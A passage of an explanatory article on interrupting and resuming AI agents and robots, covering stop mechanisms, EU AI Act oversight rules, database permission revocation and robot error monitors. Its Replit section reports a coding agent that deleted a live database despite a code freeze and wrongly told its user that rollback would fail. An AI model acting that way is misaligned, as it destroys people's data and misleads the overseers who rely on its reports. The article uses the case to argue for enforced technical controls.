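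The outbox works well for a report that the agent emails at the end. It works less well for a booking, because the agent needs the airline's reply before it can sensibly reserve a hotel. If Cordon held all three orders until the end, the airline could still refuse the flight after the hotel had accepted its order. Purchases from several companies therefore still need compensating actions. Chen and colleagues say Cordon's guarantees cover only operations it can observe, which excludes unsupported plugins and anything an outside service does after receiving a request.

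### Replit: an instruction that didn't block anything

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent then ran a command that deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. It also told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he tried one and recovered the data.

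This description comes from Lemkin's public posts, which include messages where the agent explained that it had "panicked". A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Regardless of why the agent acted, the technical problem was that the freeze existed only as text in its context, while its account still had permission to delete the data.

An enforced freeze removes that permission. In the database PostgreSQL, an administrator could run:

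```
REVOKE INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE, TRUNCATE
ON ALL TABLES IN SCHEMA public FROM agent;
```

The agent can now read the tables but can't change their rows, whatever the model outputs. The command doesn't stop a table's owner from deleting the whole table, so the agent's account must not own any tables. The agent also must not have access to an administrator's password, which it could use to restore its own permissions.

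Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, to keep an agent's mistakes during development away from customer data. He also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss and plan but not change code, and pointed to a one-click way to restore a project. A restore function limits the damage after a mistake, but users have to know that it works, and Lemkin might have given up if he had believed the agent.

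Typing "stop" into the chat adds text that the model may not read until its next step and may not follow. A reliable stop command makes the harness refuse further tool calls.

### What EU law asks of a stop function

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to intervene or interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

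The article doesn't define a safe state, so the designer has to work it out for each system. A button that switched off a flying drone's motors would halt the drone but wouldn't meet the requirement for a safe state. The people overseeing the system also have to be able to use the stop function. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

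The requirement applies to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, with some exceptions. Booking business travel isn't on the list. The requirement also applies to AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 14 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the change had taken effect.

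### Checking before resuming

A pause makes an agent's information older. If a fare changes once an hour on average, the chance that it changes during a two-hour pause is 86%. Before an agent continues, the harness should therefore:

1. Find out what happened to any action that was under way when the interrupt arrived.
2. Read the relevant facts again.
3. Renew permissions that may have expired, such as a manager's approval or a lease on an aisle.
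4. Test the conditions on which the rest of the plan depends.
5. Continue if they all hold, and otherwise change the plan.

The fourth step is the check that PLANEX made with its kernels. If the client moves the meeting back to 12 May before the agent has cancelled anything, every condition may hold again and the agent only has to finish booking the car. If the meeting stays in the following week, the condition on the date fails and the agent has to plan new bookings, but it can still use its notes on which hotels are near the client's office. The facts can change again after the check, so purchases still need conditional writes where the seller supports them.

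The cart shouldn't resume its old wheel commands either. Someone may have left a pallet in the aisle while it was stopped, and hard braking may have shifted its load. It needs to scan the aisle again and check the load before it moves. It should then start slowly in case the worker is still behind the rack.

Some work can continue during a pause. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a robot that asks a model for a correction when it discovers a problem. Meanwhile, the robot holds back any action that involves the affected objects or areas, along with later actions that depend on them, and carries on with the rest. The travel agent could similarly finish the employee's visa form while the client chooses a date, provided the form doesn't ask for that date.

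### Discarding a robot's outdated movements

Robots that commit to a sequence of movements must make the same decision within a fraction of a second. In an example from *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (2026), a robot fails to grasp a bowl. A verifier detects the failure, discards the remaining movements and has the policy replan from the current scene.

Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, developed a monitor for this purpose. A small network, trained on successful demonstrations, predicts how the features of the camera image should change after a movement. The monitor compares the predicted change with the observed one:

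$$E_t = 1 - \cos(\text{predicted change},\ \text{observed change})$$

The score is 0 if the two changes point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. The monitor raises an alarm only when the score stays above a threshold for several steps in a row. The robot then discards the rest of its action chunk and uses its policy to generate a new one. For this new chunk only, the monitor also steers the policy towards movements that should correct the error.

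The threshold is based on the median of recent scores and their typical distance from it. This adapts the monitor to the task, but it could also cause the monitor to miss a slow change, because a gradually growing error raises the threshold too. CUSUM would be better suited to that kind of drift because its reference level is fixed.

In simulated tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 60.4% when the robot only discarded old movements and planned again. Steering the new plan raised it to 64.4%, so about three quarters of the gain came from discarding and replanning. In the second-hardest group of tasks, steering slightly lowered the success rate. The paper's introduction gives a smaller overall gain, to 58.7%, for what appears to be the same baseline.

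Planning again also takes computing time, which a robot without a monitor could use to plan more often. Pan and colleagues compared the two approaches on another benchmark, RoboTwin. The robot with the monitor succeeded in 73.1% of runs, while a robot that replanned more often, with almost the same computing time per step, succeeded in 69.4%.

They also tested a real robot arm, with 60 trials for each type of task. When people moved objects during the run, the monitor raised the success rate from 40.0% to 68.3%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In ordinary pick-and-place tasks, the robot succeeded only five more times out of 60, which could easily be chance. The monitor therefore helped most when objects had moved and the robot's remaining movements were out of date.

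*VLA-Corrector* (Song, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system with the same name. After an alarm, the system discards the pending movements and adds a recovery hint to the robot's instruction. After the recovery movements, it restores the original instruction so that an old hint can't mislead the robot later. In 120 trials on a real robot, the success rate rose from 82.5% to 88.3%, a difference of seven successes, which is too few to rule out chance.

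Both systems return the robot to its original task without checking whether anyone still wants the result. If the operator has since decided that the cup should stay where it is, a robot that recovers perfectly will still move it. Before the robot continues, the harness has to check the scene and confirm that the instruction still applies.
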